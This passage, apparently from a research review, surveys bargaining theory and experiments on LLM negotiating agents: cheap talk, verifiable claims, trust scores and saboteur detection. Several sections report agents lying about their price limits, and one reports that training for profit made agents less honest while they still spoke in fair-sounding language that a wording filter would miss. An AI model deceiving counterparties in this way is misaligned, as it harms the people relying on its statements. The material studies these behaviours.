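Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983) proved in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading* that no procedure can guarantee trade exactly when it is worthwhile if the parties take part voluntarily, say whatever serves them best, and receive no outside money. This applies to sealed offers and also to procedures with many rounds, free conversation or a mediator. The theorem assumes that the parties are indifferent to risk and that each privately knows its own limit. It also assumes that the limits are independent and that each can fall anywhere in a known range, with the two ranges overlapping so that trade is sometimes worthwhile and sometimes not. In the uniform case, the 84% above is the most that any procedure can achieve.

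A mediator could ask both sides for their limits, charge the buyer the seller's stated cost and pay the seller the buyer's stated value. Neither side could then improve its own price by lying, so both might as well be honest. But if the buyer's limit is 90 and the seller's is 70, the mediator collects 70 and pays out 90. To make honesty worthwhile for both parties, it has to give each of them the whole surplus of 20, which takes 40 when the deal creates only 20.

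Goodwill alone can't remove this loss, because lying would still be rewarded. A more trusting buyer even increases the reward. The loss would disappear if someone could check the limits or pay a subsidy, or if both parties told the truth at their own expense. Developers could try to build agents that are truthful in this way, but each owner would still prefer its own agent to exaggerate.

The condition about overlapping ranges also matters, because if everyone knows that sellers' limits lie between 50 and 75 and buyers' limits between 75 and 100, a buyer and seller can always trade at 75 without believing what the other says about its limit.

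LLM agents can also trade more often than the theoretical limit allows by not bargaining as the theory assumes. *LLMs at the Bargaining Table* (Deng, Mirrokni and colleagues, 2024) found that agents run on Gemini 1.0 Ultra, now a very old model, traded about 92% of the time, compared with an upper bound of about 74% from related theoretical models. The comparison is loose because the agents had no stated beliefs about each other's limits. The theorem also applies only to parties that pursue their own interests well. Agents that concede more than they need to will close more deals, but a tougher counterpart can exploit them.

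### When cheap talk is informative

Game theorists call a message cheap talk if sending it does not directly change the sender's payoff and the receiver cannot check it. If sellers want only the highest price, they will all send whichever message brings it, so the buyer learns nothing from the message. Cheap talk can be informative when the parties' interests partly coincide.

*Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) shows how informative one side's claims can be when its interests differ somewhat from the other's. Suppose a supplier knows the right number of units for a buyer to order but wants the buyer to order 12 more. The buyer knows only that the right number is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100. If the buyer took an exact number at face value, the supplier would add 12 to it. But the supplier can credibly say "a small order" when the right number is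 below 26 and "a large order" otherwise. The buyer then orders the average for that range, which is 13 or 63. When the right number is exactly 26, the supplier wants an order of 38, which is 25 away from both, so it is indifferent. Below 26 it prefers an order of 13, and above 26 it prefers 63, so it has no reason to lie.

The message becomes vaguer as the conflict grows. Put the range on a scale from 0 to 1 and let b be the amount by which the sender wants the receiver to overshoot. Each interval is then 4b longer than the one below it, and the largest possible number of intervals is

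−1/2 + (1/2)√(1 + 2/b), rounded up.

This gives seven intervals when b is 0.01, two when b is 0.12, and one when b is 0.25 or more. With only one interval, the message carries no information.

A buyer and a seller disagree about price, but neither wants to miss a deal that would benefit both. Farrell and Gibbons (1989), in *Cheap Talk Can Matter in Bargaining*, showed that this shared interest can make some claims believable. In their model, the parties talk before making sealed offers, and what they say affects whether serious negotiation follows. A buyer with a high value is willing to admit that it is keen, even though this weakens its position on price, because it has more to lose if the talks never start. A buyer with a low value would rather seem reluctant. A buyer's claim to be interested can therefore be believable even when its claim that it can't pay more than 74 is not.

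LLM agents seem to reveal more than this theory predicts, at least in Crawford and Sobel's game. *Truthful AI Advisors* (Hasani Balyani, Mousavi Davoudi et al., 2026) collected 39,569 messages from eight models playing the sender. The models mostly stated the true number plus their own bias. With b = 0.12, their messages carried about 82% of the information in the state, compared with 18% in the most informative equilibrium. The model averages exclude Llama-3.3-70B, which often broke the required format. Telling the models to maximise their own payoff made almost no difference. Experiments cited in *Communication Enhances LLMs' Stability in Strategic Thinking* (2026) found that human senders also reveal more than theory predicts, and that human receivers often trust biased messages too much.

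A receiver can subtract such a sender's bias, so the exaggeration gains the sender nothing, but this works only if the receiver knows the bias. Hasani Balyani and colleagues fitted their decoder to many messages for which they knew the truth, whereas a buyer that meets a seller once has no such record. Senders may also stop exaggerating in this way. When told how many intervals the equilibrium has, the reasoning models named a correct interval in 20% to 99% of their messages, so they can be strategically vague when prompted.

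Talk also helps LLM agents find good trades when each holds what the other wants. In one game from *Who Should Know What?* (Erdogan, Suzgun and colleagues, 2026), two agents exchange resources, and each places its own value on a unit of each resource. When the agents knew only their own values, extending the conversation from two messages to twelve raised GPT-5.1's total gains, as a share of the maximum, by 30.6 percentage points. The increase was only 2.8 points when they already knew each other's exact values, so talking evidently made up for some of the missing information.

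Shared goals may not be enough reason for an agent to believe a message, even though they give the sender less reason to lie. In a resource-gathering simulation by Shi, Zhang and colleagues (*What Game-Theoretic Benchmarks Miss*), GPT-5.4 agents deceived in 28.65% of messages when their goals were fully aligned and in 21.65% when they were competing.

### Claims that can be checked

When sellers can prove their costs with an invoice, a buyer can learn something even from a seller that stays silent. Suppose a seller's cost is equally likely to be 70, 78 or 86, and the buyer knows that any seller could show a genuine invoice for free. A seller with a cost of 86 will show its invoice to justify a high price. The buyer then infers that a silent seller's cost is either 70 or 78, which averages 74, so a seller with a cost of 78 will show its invoice too. Only a seller with a cost of 70 stays silent,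 so the buyer can infer its cost as well. Economists call this unravelling. It fails if sellers can forge invoices, if showing one is expensive, or if the buyer can't tell whether a silent seller has one.

The argument also requires the receiver to treat proof differently from a claim, and LLM agents don't always do so. Bottazzi and Park (2026), in *Security awareness in LLM agents*, had agents for an inventor answer an investor's questions about an invention. The agents could safely reveal everything if they were running inside a secure environment that deletes the conversation when there is no deal. A judge model scored how much they revealed on a scale from 0 to 1. Across ten models, the average was 0.30 when the instructions didn't mention a secure environment and 0.45 when they included only a claim that there was one. Adding a technical check that passed raised the average only to 0.47,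 and adding one that failed lowered it to 0.09.

Models varied widely around these averages. After the positive check, Claude Sonnet 4.6's score rose from 0.24 to 0.64, while GPT-4o's fell by 0.53. The unverified claim also came from the agents' own instructions, which they have more reason to believe than a rival's message. Still, the result suggests that a seller can't count on an LLM buyer to give an invoice its proper weight.

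Verified information can also make deals worse, since a party can use it to claim a larger share. Erdogan and colleagues put facts directly into the agents' prompts, so no agent had to decide whether to believe the other. They tested price bargaining with coarse information, which revealed only whether the buyer's value exceeded the seller's cost, and with full information, which revealed both amounts. They scored an even split as 1 and no deal as 0. With six messages, full information improved the average score for seven of ten models, including GPT-6 Sol, which rose from 0.71 to 0.83. But Grok 4.7's score fell from 0.71 to 0.17. Although its agents now reached a deal every time, up from 80%, whichever side moved first took most of the surplus.

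Full information did more damage in one-shot auctions with three buyers and three sellers, where no one could revise an offer. Sellers of every model asked for more above cost when they knew the others' exact values and costs than when they knew only how the others ranked. The agents demanded too much of what the others could give up, and Claude Opus 5.5's realised gains fell from 94.6% of the maximum to 64.1%.

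A bargainer may therefore do better to prove something less specific, such as that a deal is possible, than to prove its exact limit. It could also give the details to a third party. In the resource game, Erdogan and colleagues gave the agents' exact values to a mediator and instructed it to maximise total gains. Both agents were free to refuse its proposals, and the results were close to optimal. This doesn't contradict Myerson and Satterthwaite, because the mediator got the true values from the experimenters rather than relying on the agents to report them.

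### Lying and credulity among LLM bargainers

The most direct evidence on lying about limits comes from the bargaining experiments of Miceli-Barone and colleagues. They tested five models on ten cheap groceries, with each model playing both sides. Every agent knew its own limit. Depending on the condition, both agents, only the seller, only the buyer, or neither also knew the other's limit. An agent that did not know the other's limit knew the range it came from. Each model played 80 games in each of the four conditions.

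GPT-5.2, which was given both sides' true limits, scored the transcripts for honesty and credulity. On the honesty scale, 0 meant lying outright about the limit, 1 meant making misleading but technically true claims, 2 meant withholding information without misleading, and 4 meant being helpful even against one's own interest. On the credulity scale, 0 meant ignoring or questioning everything, 2 meant weighing claims critically, and 3 meant tending to trust without pushing back.

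When only one side knew both sides' limits, it was consistently misleading, and the other side was slightly too trusting. But the uninformed side got the better deal.

| Model | Uninformed buyer's share of surplus | Uninformed seller's share of surplus | Honesty of informed seller / buyer | Credulity of uninformed buyer / seller |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 70% | 68% | 1.09 / 1.02 | 2.58 / 2.59 |
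| Claude Opus 4.7 | 69% | 64% | 1.04 / 1.01 | 2.28 / 2.61 |
| GPT-5.2 | 66% | 62% | 1.20 / 1.16 | 2.25 / 2.35 |
| GPT-5.5 | 59% | 67% | 1.13 / 1.26 | 2.31 / 2.51 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 58% | 64% | 1.25 / 1.23 | 2.48 / 2.69 |

Standard theory instead predicts that the informed side takes most of the surplus. Miceli-Barone and colleagues explain the result by anchoring, in which an extreme opening offer pulls the final price towards it. An uninformed buyer opens near the bottom of the seller's possible range. A seller that knows the buyer's limit may be less likely to open with an absurdly high price, although the experiment doesn't test this. They also attribute the price differences to the credulity of the uninformed side, which can't be right because that side gained.

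They treated an even split of the surplus as the game-theoretic solution and measured how far prices were from it. Average prices were within 7% of the surplus when both sides knew both limits, 8% to 21% away when only one side did, and 10% or less away when neither side knew both. An uneven split isn't necessarily a mistake. If both sides know the limits and submit sealed offers, any price between the limits can be an equilibrium, because a party that expects the other to insist on 72 does best to offer 72 itself.

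At least 97.5% of games ended in a deal in every condition. Sellers' limits for rice ran from $1.20 to $2.10 and buyers' from $2.10 to $3.00, so any pair could have traded at $2.10 without communicating. Because the ranges didn't overlap, the high deal rate isn't evidence against Myerson and Satterthwaite's theorem.

Lying can be profitable. In one game where neither side knew the other's limit, a Claude Opus 4.7 seller with a limit of $1.32 for a loaf of bread said it couldn't go below $2.30. The buyer's limit was $2.64, and they traded at $2.30, which gave the seller 74% of the surplus. Miceli-Barone and colleagues also observe that the five models differed in honesty but earned almost the same average profit. This doesn't show that lying is unprofitable, because each model played against itself. The two sides' shares add up to 100% whenever they trade, so the average has to be close to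 half however much the agents lie.

### Training for profit

A better test is to change one side and keep the other fixed, which Miceli-Barone and colleagues did with a smaller model, Qwen3-8B. They trained it with reinforcement learning, which makes rewarded behaviour more likely, using two methods, GRPO and CISPO. The reward was the agent's share of the surplus, or zero if there was no deal, with no separate reward or penalty for lying. They then compared each trained agent with the original on identical games.

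When only the buyer knew both limits, as in its training, training the buyer lowered the price by about 45% of the surplus and the buyer's honesty score by about 0.35. Training the seller raised the price by 35% of the surplus with GRPO and 47% with CISPO, and lowered the seller's honesty score by 0.44 and 0.72 respectively. The CISPO seller's average price was slightly above the buyer's limit, so the untrained buyer lost money on a typical deal. But the CISPO seller lost more deals, and its average profit rose by only 18% of the surplus, compared with 31% for the GRPO seller.

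When neither side knew the other's limit, training made buyers slightly more credulous (up by about 0.11) and sellers much less credulous (down by 0.40 to 0.65). Untrained buyers facing the GRPO seller scored 0.46 higher for credulity in the condition that seller was trained in, even though training had made it less honest. The judge may have partly treated the high prices themselves as a sign of trust.

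When one model trained in both roles against itself, the result favoured the seller and more talks failed. When only the buyer knew both limits, the share of the available surplus that the parties captured fell from 90% to 83% with CISPO.

These agents didn't sound dishonest. In one game over salt, the trained seller said it wanted a fair price that benefited both parties, while asking $7.00 of a buyer whose limit was $6.17. They traded at $6.50. A filter that looked only for suspicious wording would have found little. These findings come from one small model with its reasoning mode turned off, in games where the agents wouldn't deal with each other again, so the size of the effect may differ for stronger agents.

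### Honest agents with false information

An agent can make a false statement without lying if its owner has misinformed it. In *Talking terms*, a 2025 study of supply-chain contracts, Kirshner, Pan and Wu tested LLM agents under public, private, ambiguous and deceptive cost information. When the researchers deceived agents into believing their own costs were higher than they were, the supplier could gain at the expense of the retailer and the supply chain's total profit.

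In the running example, the seller's owner tells its agent that the limit is 86 when it is really 70. The agent sincerely says it can't go below 86, and the buyer pays 88. The owner earns 18 instead of the 10 it would get from an even split. But if the buyer's limit had been 84, the talks would have ended without a deal, and the owner would have lost a profitable sale by misleading its own agent. Exaggeration destroys deals this way whether or not the agent knows about it.

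The agents' eagerness to settle probably makes the deception more effective. Kirshner, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *AI exhibits human-like bargaining behaviour*, found the agents more inclined to agree than people in an earlier experiment. The researchers attribute this to the agents' short-sighted view that any agreement is better than none.

A buyer therefore learns less than it might expect from knowing that the seller uses a model with a reputation for honesty. The model's honesty only ensures that it reports what it was told. To rely on the seller's claims, the buyer would also need to trust whoever wrote the model's instructions, or see evidence from outside the conversation.

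### How much to discount a claim

Coleman's rule for relying on a promise also works for a statement. For example, a seller says it will accept no less than 86, and the buyer, who will pay at most 90, can make one final offer of either 88 or 80. If the claim is true, offering 88 earns the buyer 2 and offering 80 earns nothing, so believing the claim gains the buyer 2. If the seller would accept as little as 70, offering 88 still earns 2 but offering 80 would earn 10, so believing the claim loses the buyer 8. The buyer should therefore act on the claim only if it is at least 80% likely to be true, which is 8 / (2 + 8).

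The chance that a claim is true depends on who else would make it. Suppose half of all sellers have a limit of 86 and always say so, and the other half have a limit of 70 and claim 86 with probability q. After hearing the claim, the buyer should put the chance that it is true at 1 / (1 + q), which is at least 80% only if q is 0.25 or less. If every seller would make the claim, q is 1 and the chance is 50%, the same as before the seller spoke.

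Ignoring a claim in this way is different from assuming that it is false. If 90% of sellers had a limit of 86, the buyer should offer 88 even when every seller would claim 86. The claim gives the buyer no new information, but the 90% share is already good reason to think the seller's costs are high.

Starting with q close to 1 seems sensible for statements about price limits. Both theory and the bargaining experiments suggest that sellers with low limits will often claim high ones, and a buyer usually can't tell whether a developer has trained the other agent for profit. Statements about which issues matter most to a party deserve more weight, because both sides can gain when they are accurate. Agents may differ in how well they make these estimates. On *TERMS-Bench*, the leading models nearly always reached a deal but varied in how well calibrated their beliefs were.

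Challenging a claim often takes little effort. In one negotiation that Erdogan and colleagues describe, a GPT-5.1 agent said that no beneficial trade existed. The Gemini agent disputed this and secured an exchange with the largest possible total gain. In another, a GPT-5.1 agent called its offer "more balanced" although the offer raised its own share from 26.7% to 93.3%. The other agent objected, and the two reached a more even deal. These are selected cases, but in both the agent could check the claim against the offers.

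An agent can also calculate its own profit before it accepts a deal, which doesn't depend on the other side's honesty. Liang and Xu (2026) ran 9,840 simulated supply-chain negotiations for *When LLM Agents Negotiate* and recommend automating this check. The weakest tier of models accepted contracts that lost money for one party in 19.2% of cases, compared with 0.6% for the middle tier and none for the strongest. The check stops an agent from accepting a deal worse than its limit, but it doesn't protect the agent's share of the surplus. A buyer with a limit of 90 that pays 88 to a seller with a limit of 70 would pass the check while getting only 2 of the 20 in surplus.

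## Does more trust lead to more and better agreements?

An agent that doubts everything it hears will rarely overpay because of a lie, but it may miss gains that depend on sharing information. Suppose the buyer with a limit of 90 needs the item this week. Express delivery is worth 12 to the buyer and costs the seller 4, so including it would raise the total surplus from 20 to 28. The seller won't think to offer it unless the buyer mentions the rush, but once the buyer does, the seller can charge 10 for it and leave the buyer only 2 of the extra 8. A buyer that trusts the seller is more likely to mention the rush, which increases their combined surplus more than the buyer's own.

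### Trust among human negotiators

Human negotiators show a similar pattern. *Interpersonal Trust Within Negotiations* (Kong, Dirks and Ferrin, 2014) combined 38 samples of people negotiating in pairs. A negotiator's trust in the other side had a correlation of 0.26 with the pair's joint result (20 samples, 2,327 people), but only 0.10 with the negotiator's own result (8 samples, 1,186 people). Squaring these correlations shows that trust shared about 7% of its variation with joint results and 1% with the negotiator's own. Trust correlated much more strongly with satisfaction, at 0.48.

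Trusting negotiators shared more information and looked harder for trade-offs between issues (a correlation of 0.32), and they used fewer hard tactics such as extreme offers (−0.30). Both kinds of behaviour went with better joint results but slightly worse results for the person who trusted. The correlation between trust and the joint result was 0.39 when the parties could trade every issue against another and 0.09 when they could trade none. When price is the only issue, trust can raise the joint result only by preventing a breakdown.

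It is less clear that trust caused the better results. The correlation between trust and the joint result was 0.11 when researchers measured or induced trust before the talks, compared with 0.28 when they measured it at about the same time as the result. People who have just made a good deal probably report more trust because of it.

Trust that both sides shared had a stronger link with the joint result (0.37) than one person's trust did (0.20), although the first figure comes from only four samples. Ji (2024), in *A Dyadic Understanding of Trust in Negotiations*, tested this directly in two studies. In the first, 60 pairs of MBA students settled a dispute over a carpentry bill. In the second, Ji manipulated how much each partner trusted the other in 121 pairs of undergraduates. Their case seemed to have no zone of agreement until they shared information. In both studies, pairs whose levels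 of trust matched were more satisfied than pairs with one-sided trust.

These results are about how people felt about the outcome, the process and the relationship, not the terms they agreed on. In the first study, trust measured after the talks correlated with satisfaction at about 0.8, but one of the satisfaction questions asked whether the negotiation had made the person trust the partner. Trust measured before the talks correlated with satisfaction at 0.38 for one role and 0.16 for the other.

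Kong and colleagues did not analyse how often talks ended in agreement, and they excluded talks among more than two parties. Sarker and colleagues' experiment with LLM agents covers both.

### Twenty games with a saboteur

TASMAN (Trust-Augmented Strategic Multi-Agent Negotiation), a framework by Sarker and colleagues, uses the five-party game described earlier, in which a package passes if at least four parties accept it.

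In the first game, five parties negotiate permits for freight hubs on the streets of Chicago. One of them, SkyDrop Logistics, has a private score for every option. Its favourite rule on noise and emissions is worth 44 points and an acceptable alternative 27. On workforce policy, its favourite is worth 26 and the next best 11. A deal with all its favourites would score 100, and no deal is worth 62. If SkyDrop accepted the lower-scoring options on these two issues and got its favourites on the other three, it would score 68, which is still better than no deal.

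The other honest parties have similar private scores but different favourites. In groups like this one, only 8 to 10 of the 1,024 possible packages leave all four honest parties better off than no deal. The saboteur's reservation value is above 100, so no package benefits it, but it can block one only if another party also rejects it.

A game lasts up to 15 rounds, so each party makes at most three proposals, and the first package to pass ends the game. Each agent then privately updates its trust in the other four, and the same parties start on a new project. The agents don't see transcripts of earlier games, so they carry forward only their trust scores. Sarker and colleagues ran this 20-game sequence ten times for each condition, for a total of 200 games per condition.

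They also gave the honest parties different temperaments. They prompted some to be pragmatic and accept a package that met their limit and gave them one or two of their top options. They prompted others to be hard bargainers and reject offers that only just met their limit, unless they had strong evidence that the other parties had nothing more to give. Some groups had two hard bargainers and others had one, with different private scores.

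Agents in the baseline condition had no trust scores. In the "scores only" condition, each agent saw its scores and a short definition of them. In the "guided" condition, it also received advice on how to use them. For example, agents were told that an acceptable package from a trusted party was probably close to the best available, and that a proposer shouldn't make concessions for a vote it would never win.

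### Three ways to calculate trust

The first method adapts the system for electronic commerce described in *The Beta Reputation System* (Jøsang and Ismail, 2002). After each game, the language model counts the good and bad events it saw from each counterpart, and ordinary code turns the counts into a score. An event is good if the counterpart accepts an offer that meets its own stated conditions, and bad if it demands an option, rejects it when offered, and then demands it again. Firmness or a rejection alone doesn't count as bad, which protects honest hard bargainers.

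Let P be the number of good events in a game and N the number of bad ones. The code keeps a running total of good evidence G and bad evidence B, both starting at zero, and updates them after each game:

G(new) = 0.9 × G + P / (P + N)

B(new) = 0.9 × B + N / (P + N)

trust = (G + 1) / (G + B + 2)

If there were no events, it only multiplies the old totals by 0.9. The added 1 and 2 have the same effect as starting with one good and one bad event, so trust in a stranger is 0.5. (The name comes from the beta distribution, which describes how likely each possible value of an unknown probability is after a number of successes and failures. The trust score is its average.)

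| Game | Good events | Bad events | G | B | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | – | – | 0 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 3 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.58 |
| 2 | 0 | 2 | 0.68 | 1.23 | 0.43 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 0.61 | 1.10 | 0.43 |

Each game adds at most one unit of evidence, so 30 good events and 10 bad ones would have given the same 0.58 as 3 and 1. A counterpart with a perfect record scores 0.67 after one game and 0.84 after five, and can never reach 0.92. If its sixth game contains only bad events, its score falls to 0.70. The formula weighs good and bad evidence equally, unlike rules that make trust fall faster than it rises. The score summarises consistency and cooperation in past games, so 0.84 doesn't mean an 84% chance that the party will vote for the next package.

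The second method is a fixed rubric. The model calculates five measures for each counterpart:

- how often its rejection helped to defeat a package by the smallest margin,
- how much support its own proposals got,
- how often it rejected packages that most others accepted,
- how often its own proposals failed by the smallest margin,
- how often its votes contradicted its stated priorities.

The model sets the weight of each measure and combines the measures into a signal between 0 and 1. The new score is a running average of the kind described earlier, with a memory parameter of 0.7, so a signal of 0.2 lowers a score of 0.5 to 0.41.

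In the third method, which Sarker and colleagues call free-form, the model chooses its own criteria and produces the signal directly, then applies the same average. The agents reported giving 73% to 77% of the weight to consistency and willingness to compromise and at most 3.3% to obstruction, although the agent they most needed to identify was there to obstruct.

### Identifying the saboteur

Sarker and colleagues counted the saboteur as detected when an honest agent trusted it less than any other counterpart. Each agent has four counterparts, so a random ranking would detect it about a quarter of the time. In groups with two hard bargainers, the agents detected the saboteur in 82.5% to 100% of assessments by the fifth game. These figures are for Gemini-2.5-Flash and Grok-4.1-Fast with reasoning on, the two models used for the main results. In most runs, all five parties used the same model.

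Averaged over all 20 games, the free-form method worked best for Gemini (about 98%) and worst for Grok (75% to 89%). The rubric worked worst for Gemini (74% to 77%) and best for Grok (95% to 97%). The beta method stayed between 89% and 96% for both, so it seems the safest choice for a developer who hasn't tested a particular model. Agents using the guided free-form method detected a Gemini saboteur more often (96.6% to 98.8% of assessments) than a Grok saboteur (89.2% to 96.0%).

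Ranking parties by trust score can reveal a saboteur even when agents don't strongly distrust it. Under the beta method, the saboteur's average score stayed between 0.42 and 0.51, close to a stranger's, while the honest parties' scores rose to between 0.75 and 0.80. Agents recorded much more good evidence about honest parties than bad evidence about the saboteur.

The rubric had a different problem. A package needs two rejections to fail, so when an honest hard bargainer and the saboteur together reject one, they receive equal blame. Gemini agents using the rubric ranked honest parties below the saboteur in about 10% of comparisons. Only 27% to 30% of their votes on proposers with low trust scores concerned the saboteur, and most of the rest concerned honest hard bargainers.

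An agent's role also affected its judgment. With the guided free-form method, Grok's hard bargainers gave the saboteur an average score of 0.56, while its pragmatic agents gave it 0.31. The agents' notes suggest that hard bargainers often took constant rejection as a sign of reliability, while pragmatic agents took it as unwillingness to cooperate.

### What happened to agreement

The table gives the percentage of games that ended in agreement. "Two hard" and "one hard" refer to the number of hard bargainers in the group.

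| Condition | Gemini, two hard | Gemini, one hard | Grok, two hard | Grok, one hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No trust scores | 47.0 | 36.5 | 41.5 | 45.5 |
| Beta, scores only | 53.0 | 45.0 | 45.5 | 35.5 |
| Beta, guided | 50.5 | 46.0 | 50.5 | 68.5 |
| Rubric, scores only | 48.5 | 43.0 | 41.0 | 37.0 |
| Rubric, guided | 45.0 | 42.5 | 52.0 | 58.0 |
| Free-form, scores only | 47.0 | 48.5 | 46.5 | 45.0 |
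| Free-form, guided | 47.0 | 52.5 | 53.5 | 68.5 |

Trust scores alone produced no statistically significant rise in agreement for either model. With guidance, Grok's agreement rate rose by 9 to 23 percentage points over the baseline. The confidence intervals exclude zero for the free-form gains in both kinds of group and for the beta gain with one hard bargainer.

Gemini gained much less, even though it produced the most accurate trust scores. Its largest gain was 16 points, with the guided free-form method in groups with one hard bargainer. In groups with two hard bargainers, none of its conditions changed agreement significantly. Adding guidance to the scores made no significant difference under any method.

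Grok's agents made more deals but not better ones. Under the guided free-form method, the honest parties' average surplus over all games, counting a breakdown as zero, rose by 28% with two hard bargainers and by 45% with one. Dividing by the share of games that ended in a deal shows that the surplus per deal went from about 18.9 points without trust scores to 18.7 with guided trust when there were two hard bargainers, and from about 12.9 to 12.4 when there was one. The whole gain therefore came from fewer breakdowns. The deals also came about two rounds sooner.

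This differs from the human studies, where trust was associated with better joint results. This may be because the LLM agents already had a description of what each party was likely to care about, so they relied less on trust to draw out that information. The scores also reflected how the parties behaved and gave little information about what they wanted.

Raising every agent's initial trust made little difference to how often they reached agreement. When Sarker and colleagues ran Grok with the guided free-form method, the agreement rate was 51.5% with starting trust scores of 0.1 and 53.5% with scores of either 0.5 or 0.9. Agents that started at 0.1 detected the saboteur 14 percentage points more often than those that started at 0.9. In this game, differences between the trust scores seem to matter more than their overall level.

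### Separating trust from the advice about it

The guided agents received written guidance as well as trust scores, and the guidance on its own might have made them more willing to settle. Sarker and colleagues tested this by giving agents the same guidance but fixing every score at 0.5. Agreement fell 5.0 to 5.5 points below the baseline in three of the four combinations of model and group. It rose 3.5 points for Grok with one hard bargainer, much less than the guided agents gained in that setting. The guidance therefore did not produce the guided agents' gains without useful scores.

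The agents might also have responded to any set of unequal scores, since these would give them a reason to favour some proposals, so a second control drew new random scores before every game. Agreement differed from the baseline by −3 to +10 points, and no difference was statistically significant. Real scores did better than random ones in 11 of the 12 guided conditions.

The evidence is stronger for groups with one hard bargainer than for groups with two. With one, free-form trust beat random scores by 19 points for Gemini and 13 for Grok, and both confidence intervals exclude zero. With two, Grok's real scores beat random ones by only 4 to 7 points, which could easily be chance with 200 games per condition.

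The third control tested whether guidance raised agreement by helping agents form more accurate trust scores or by changing how agents used the scores. Sarker and colleagues took the scores that Grok agents had formed without guidance and replayed them to guided agents. With one hard bargainer, agreement rose by an average of 25.0 points over the scores-only condition, compared with 25.8 points when guided agents formed their own scores. Almost all of the improvement therefore came from how agents used the scores.

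### The trust-agreement gap

Sarker and colleagues use the term "trust-agreement gap" for the value that agents leave unused. The gap is how much a model's agreement rate would rise if it kept its current trust scores but had the best possible instructions for using them.

The exact gap is unknown because nobody can try every possible instruction. But if one instruction raises agreement by 10 points with the same scores, the gap is at least 10 points. The replay control gives such lower bounds for Grok.

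| Group and method | Scores only (%) | Same scores, guided (%) | Lower bound on the gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One hard, beta | 35.5 | 66.0 | 30.5 |
| One hard, rubric | 37.0 | 65.0 | 28.0 |
| One hard, free-form | 45.0 | 61.5 | 16.5 |
| Two hard, beta | 45.5 | 49.0 | 3.5 |
| Two hard, rubric | 41.0 | 49.0 | 8.0 |
| Two hard, free-form | 46.5 | 50.0 | 3.5 |

With one hard bargainer, all three confidence intervals exclude zero. Under the beta method, 64.5% of the scores-only games failed, so recovering 30.5 points avoids about 47% of the failures. The share of failures avoided is 44% for the rubric and 30% for free-form trust. With two hard bargainers, the intervals include zero, so there may have been no gap for this guidance to close. Gemini didn't take part in the replay. Its agreement rate barely changed with guidance, which could mean it already used its scores well or this advice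 didn't help it.

The large bounds partly reflect how badly Grok did with unexplained scores. With one hard bargainer, its agreement rate was 45.5% with no scores and 35.5% with beta scores alone. Replayed scores with guidance added 16 to 20.5 points compared with no scores, which is still a large gain but smaller than the gain over unexplained scores.

The guidance also contained tactical advice suited to this game. It reminded proposers that a package fails once two other parties reject it, so a party they can't win over uses up the one rejection the package can survive. The fixed-score control shows that this advice wasn't enough for agents who didn't know whom to distrust. But some of the measured gap may come from agents failing to count votes.

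### Why honest parties rejected acceptable deals

The agents' private reasoning shows how this happened. Most failed games included a near miss, in which an honest party proposed a package that would have left every honest party better off than no deal, but the saboteur and one hard bargainer rejected it. With two hard bargainers and trust scores, near misses occurred in about 90% of Gemini's failed games and up to 48% of Grok's.

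Some hard bargainers trusted the proposer but expected a better offer later. One wrote that despite the proposer's high score, "it is too early to assume other parties have given all they can." Another turned down a package worth 77 points in the hope of one worth 92. If ending without a deal was worth 62 points to that agent, as it was to SkyDrop in the first game, the agent gave up a 15-point gain over no deal for a chance at a 30-point gain. Rejecting the package is the better choice on average only if the chance of getting the better one is above one half, and in most conditions about half of the games or more ended without a deal.

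Other agents miscounted the votes. A package passes if only the saboteur rejects it, so an honest party that expects that rejection should realise that its own vote may be decisive. Instead, an agent that expected the saboteur to reject a package concluded that the deal would fail "regardless of my vote." The hard bargainers whose rejections blocked these deals had usually detected the saboteur, but they recognised in only 0.8% of cases that their own votes were decisive.

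Trust influenced how agents voted. When an offer met their limit, agents accepted it 46% to 58% of the time from proposers they trusted and 19% to 42% of the time from proposers they distrusted. Trust never led an agent to accept an offer below its limit.

Guidance changed the proposals as well as the votes. The share of proposals designed to pass without the saboteur's support was at most 13% without trust scores, 19% to 37% with scores only, and 41% to 52% with guidance. When Grok's hard bargainers settled, they cited the saboteur's constant blocking as a reason to stop waiting in 35% of cases with scores only and 62% with the same scores plus guidance. Gemini's hard bargainers ignored or set aside trust in 74% to 94% of the rejections that made a deal fail, compared with 10% to 16% for Grok's.

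An agent's written reasoning may not be the real cause of its vote. The replay control independently supports this account, since Grok's hard bargainers rejected acceptable packages 4 to 8 points less often when they received guidance with unchanged scores.

### Other models and other games

Gemini-2.5-Flash and Grok-4.1-Fast are small, fast models that their developers have since superseded. Sarker and colleagues chose them because they stayed within their limits and often failed to agree, which left room for trust to help. The team also tested DeepSeek-V4-Flash and GPT-5.4-Mini with reasoning on, in groups with two hard bargainers. These models agreed in 94.5% and 95.5% of games without trust scores, and in 92.5% to 99.0% with them.

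Trust still seems to have made their talks quicker. With guided beta scores, DeepSeek's hard bargainers rejected 47% of the packages that met their limits, down from 58%, and deals took 6.0 rounds on average, down from 7.0. For GPT-5.4-Mini, the guided free-form method reduced rejections from 47% to 37% and the time to a deal from 5.5 rounds to 4.7. Trust may make less difference to whether stronger models reach agreement, but they nearly always agree in this game, so it can't show much of a difference, though a harder game might.

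Agents with trust scores can also get worse results. With reasoning turned off, Grok-4.1-Fast agents using the guided rubric detected the saboteur 93.5% of the time, but the agreement rate fell from 66.5% to 41.0% and the honest parties' surplus fell by almost half. The guided free-form method raised the agreement rate to 76.0%. Without trust scores, this model often accepted packages below its limit, so some of the lost agreements may have been bad ones. But the fall in surplus means the honest parties did worse overall.

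The role prompts probably affected the size of the results. The hard bargainers were instructed not to be moved by time pressure or repeated offers, but they could be moved by evidence about the other parties, and the guidance told them that high trust scores were such evidence. Agents without these instructions might respond less to trust, or might reject fewer acceptable offers in the first place.

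The experiment also had only one saboteur, which kept the same identity and aim for all 20 games. With two saboteurs and the same voting rule, the honest parties might never pass a package even if they identified both, because two rejections are enough to defeat it. A saboteur that cooperated for several games before obstructing would be harder to detect, since its scores would still reflect its earlier cooperation.

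## How is trust between AI agents created, and how is it exploited?

Sarker and colleagues' agents built up their trust scores over 20 games, but two agents meeting for the first time have no such record. Each has only what its model learned in training, its owner's instructions and the conversation so far. Anyone who can add to the instructions or the conversation can change how much the agent trusts the other, whether or not what they add is true.

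### Small talk, scripts and instructions

Buyl and colleagues compared three ways of making one agent (the trustor) rely on another (the trustee). Both agents in a pair ran on the same model.

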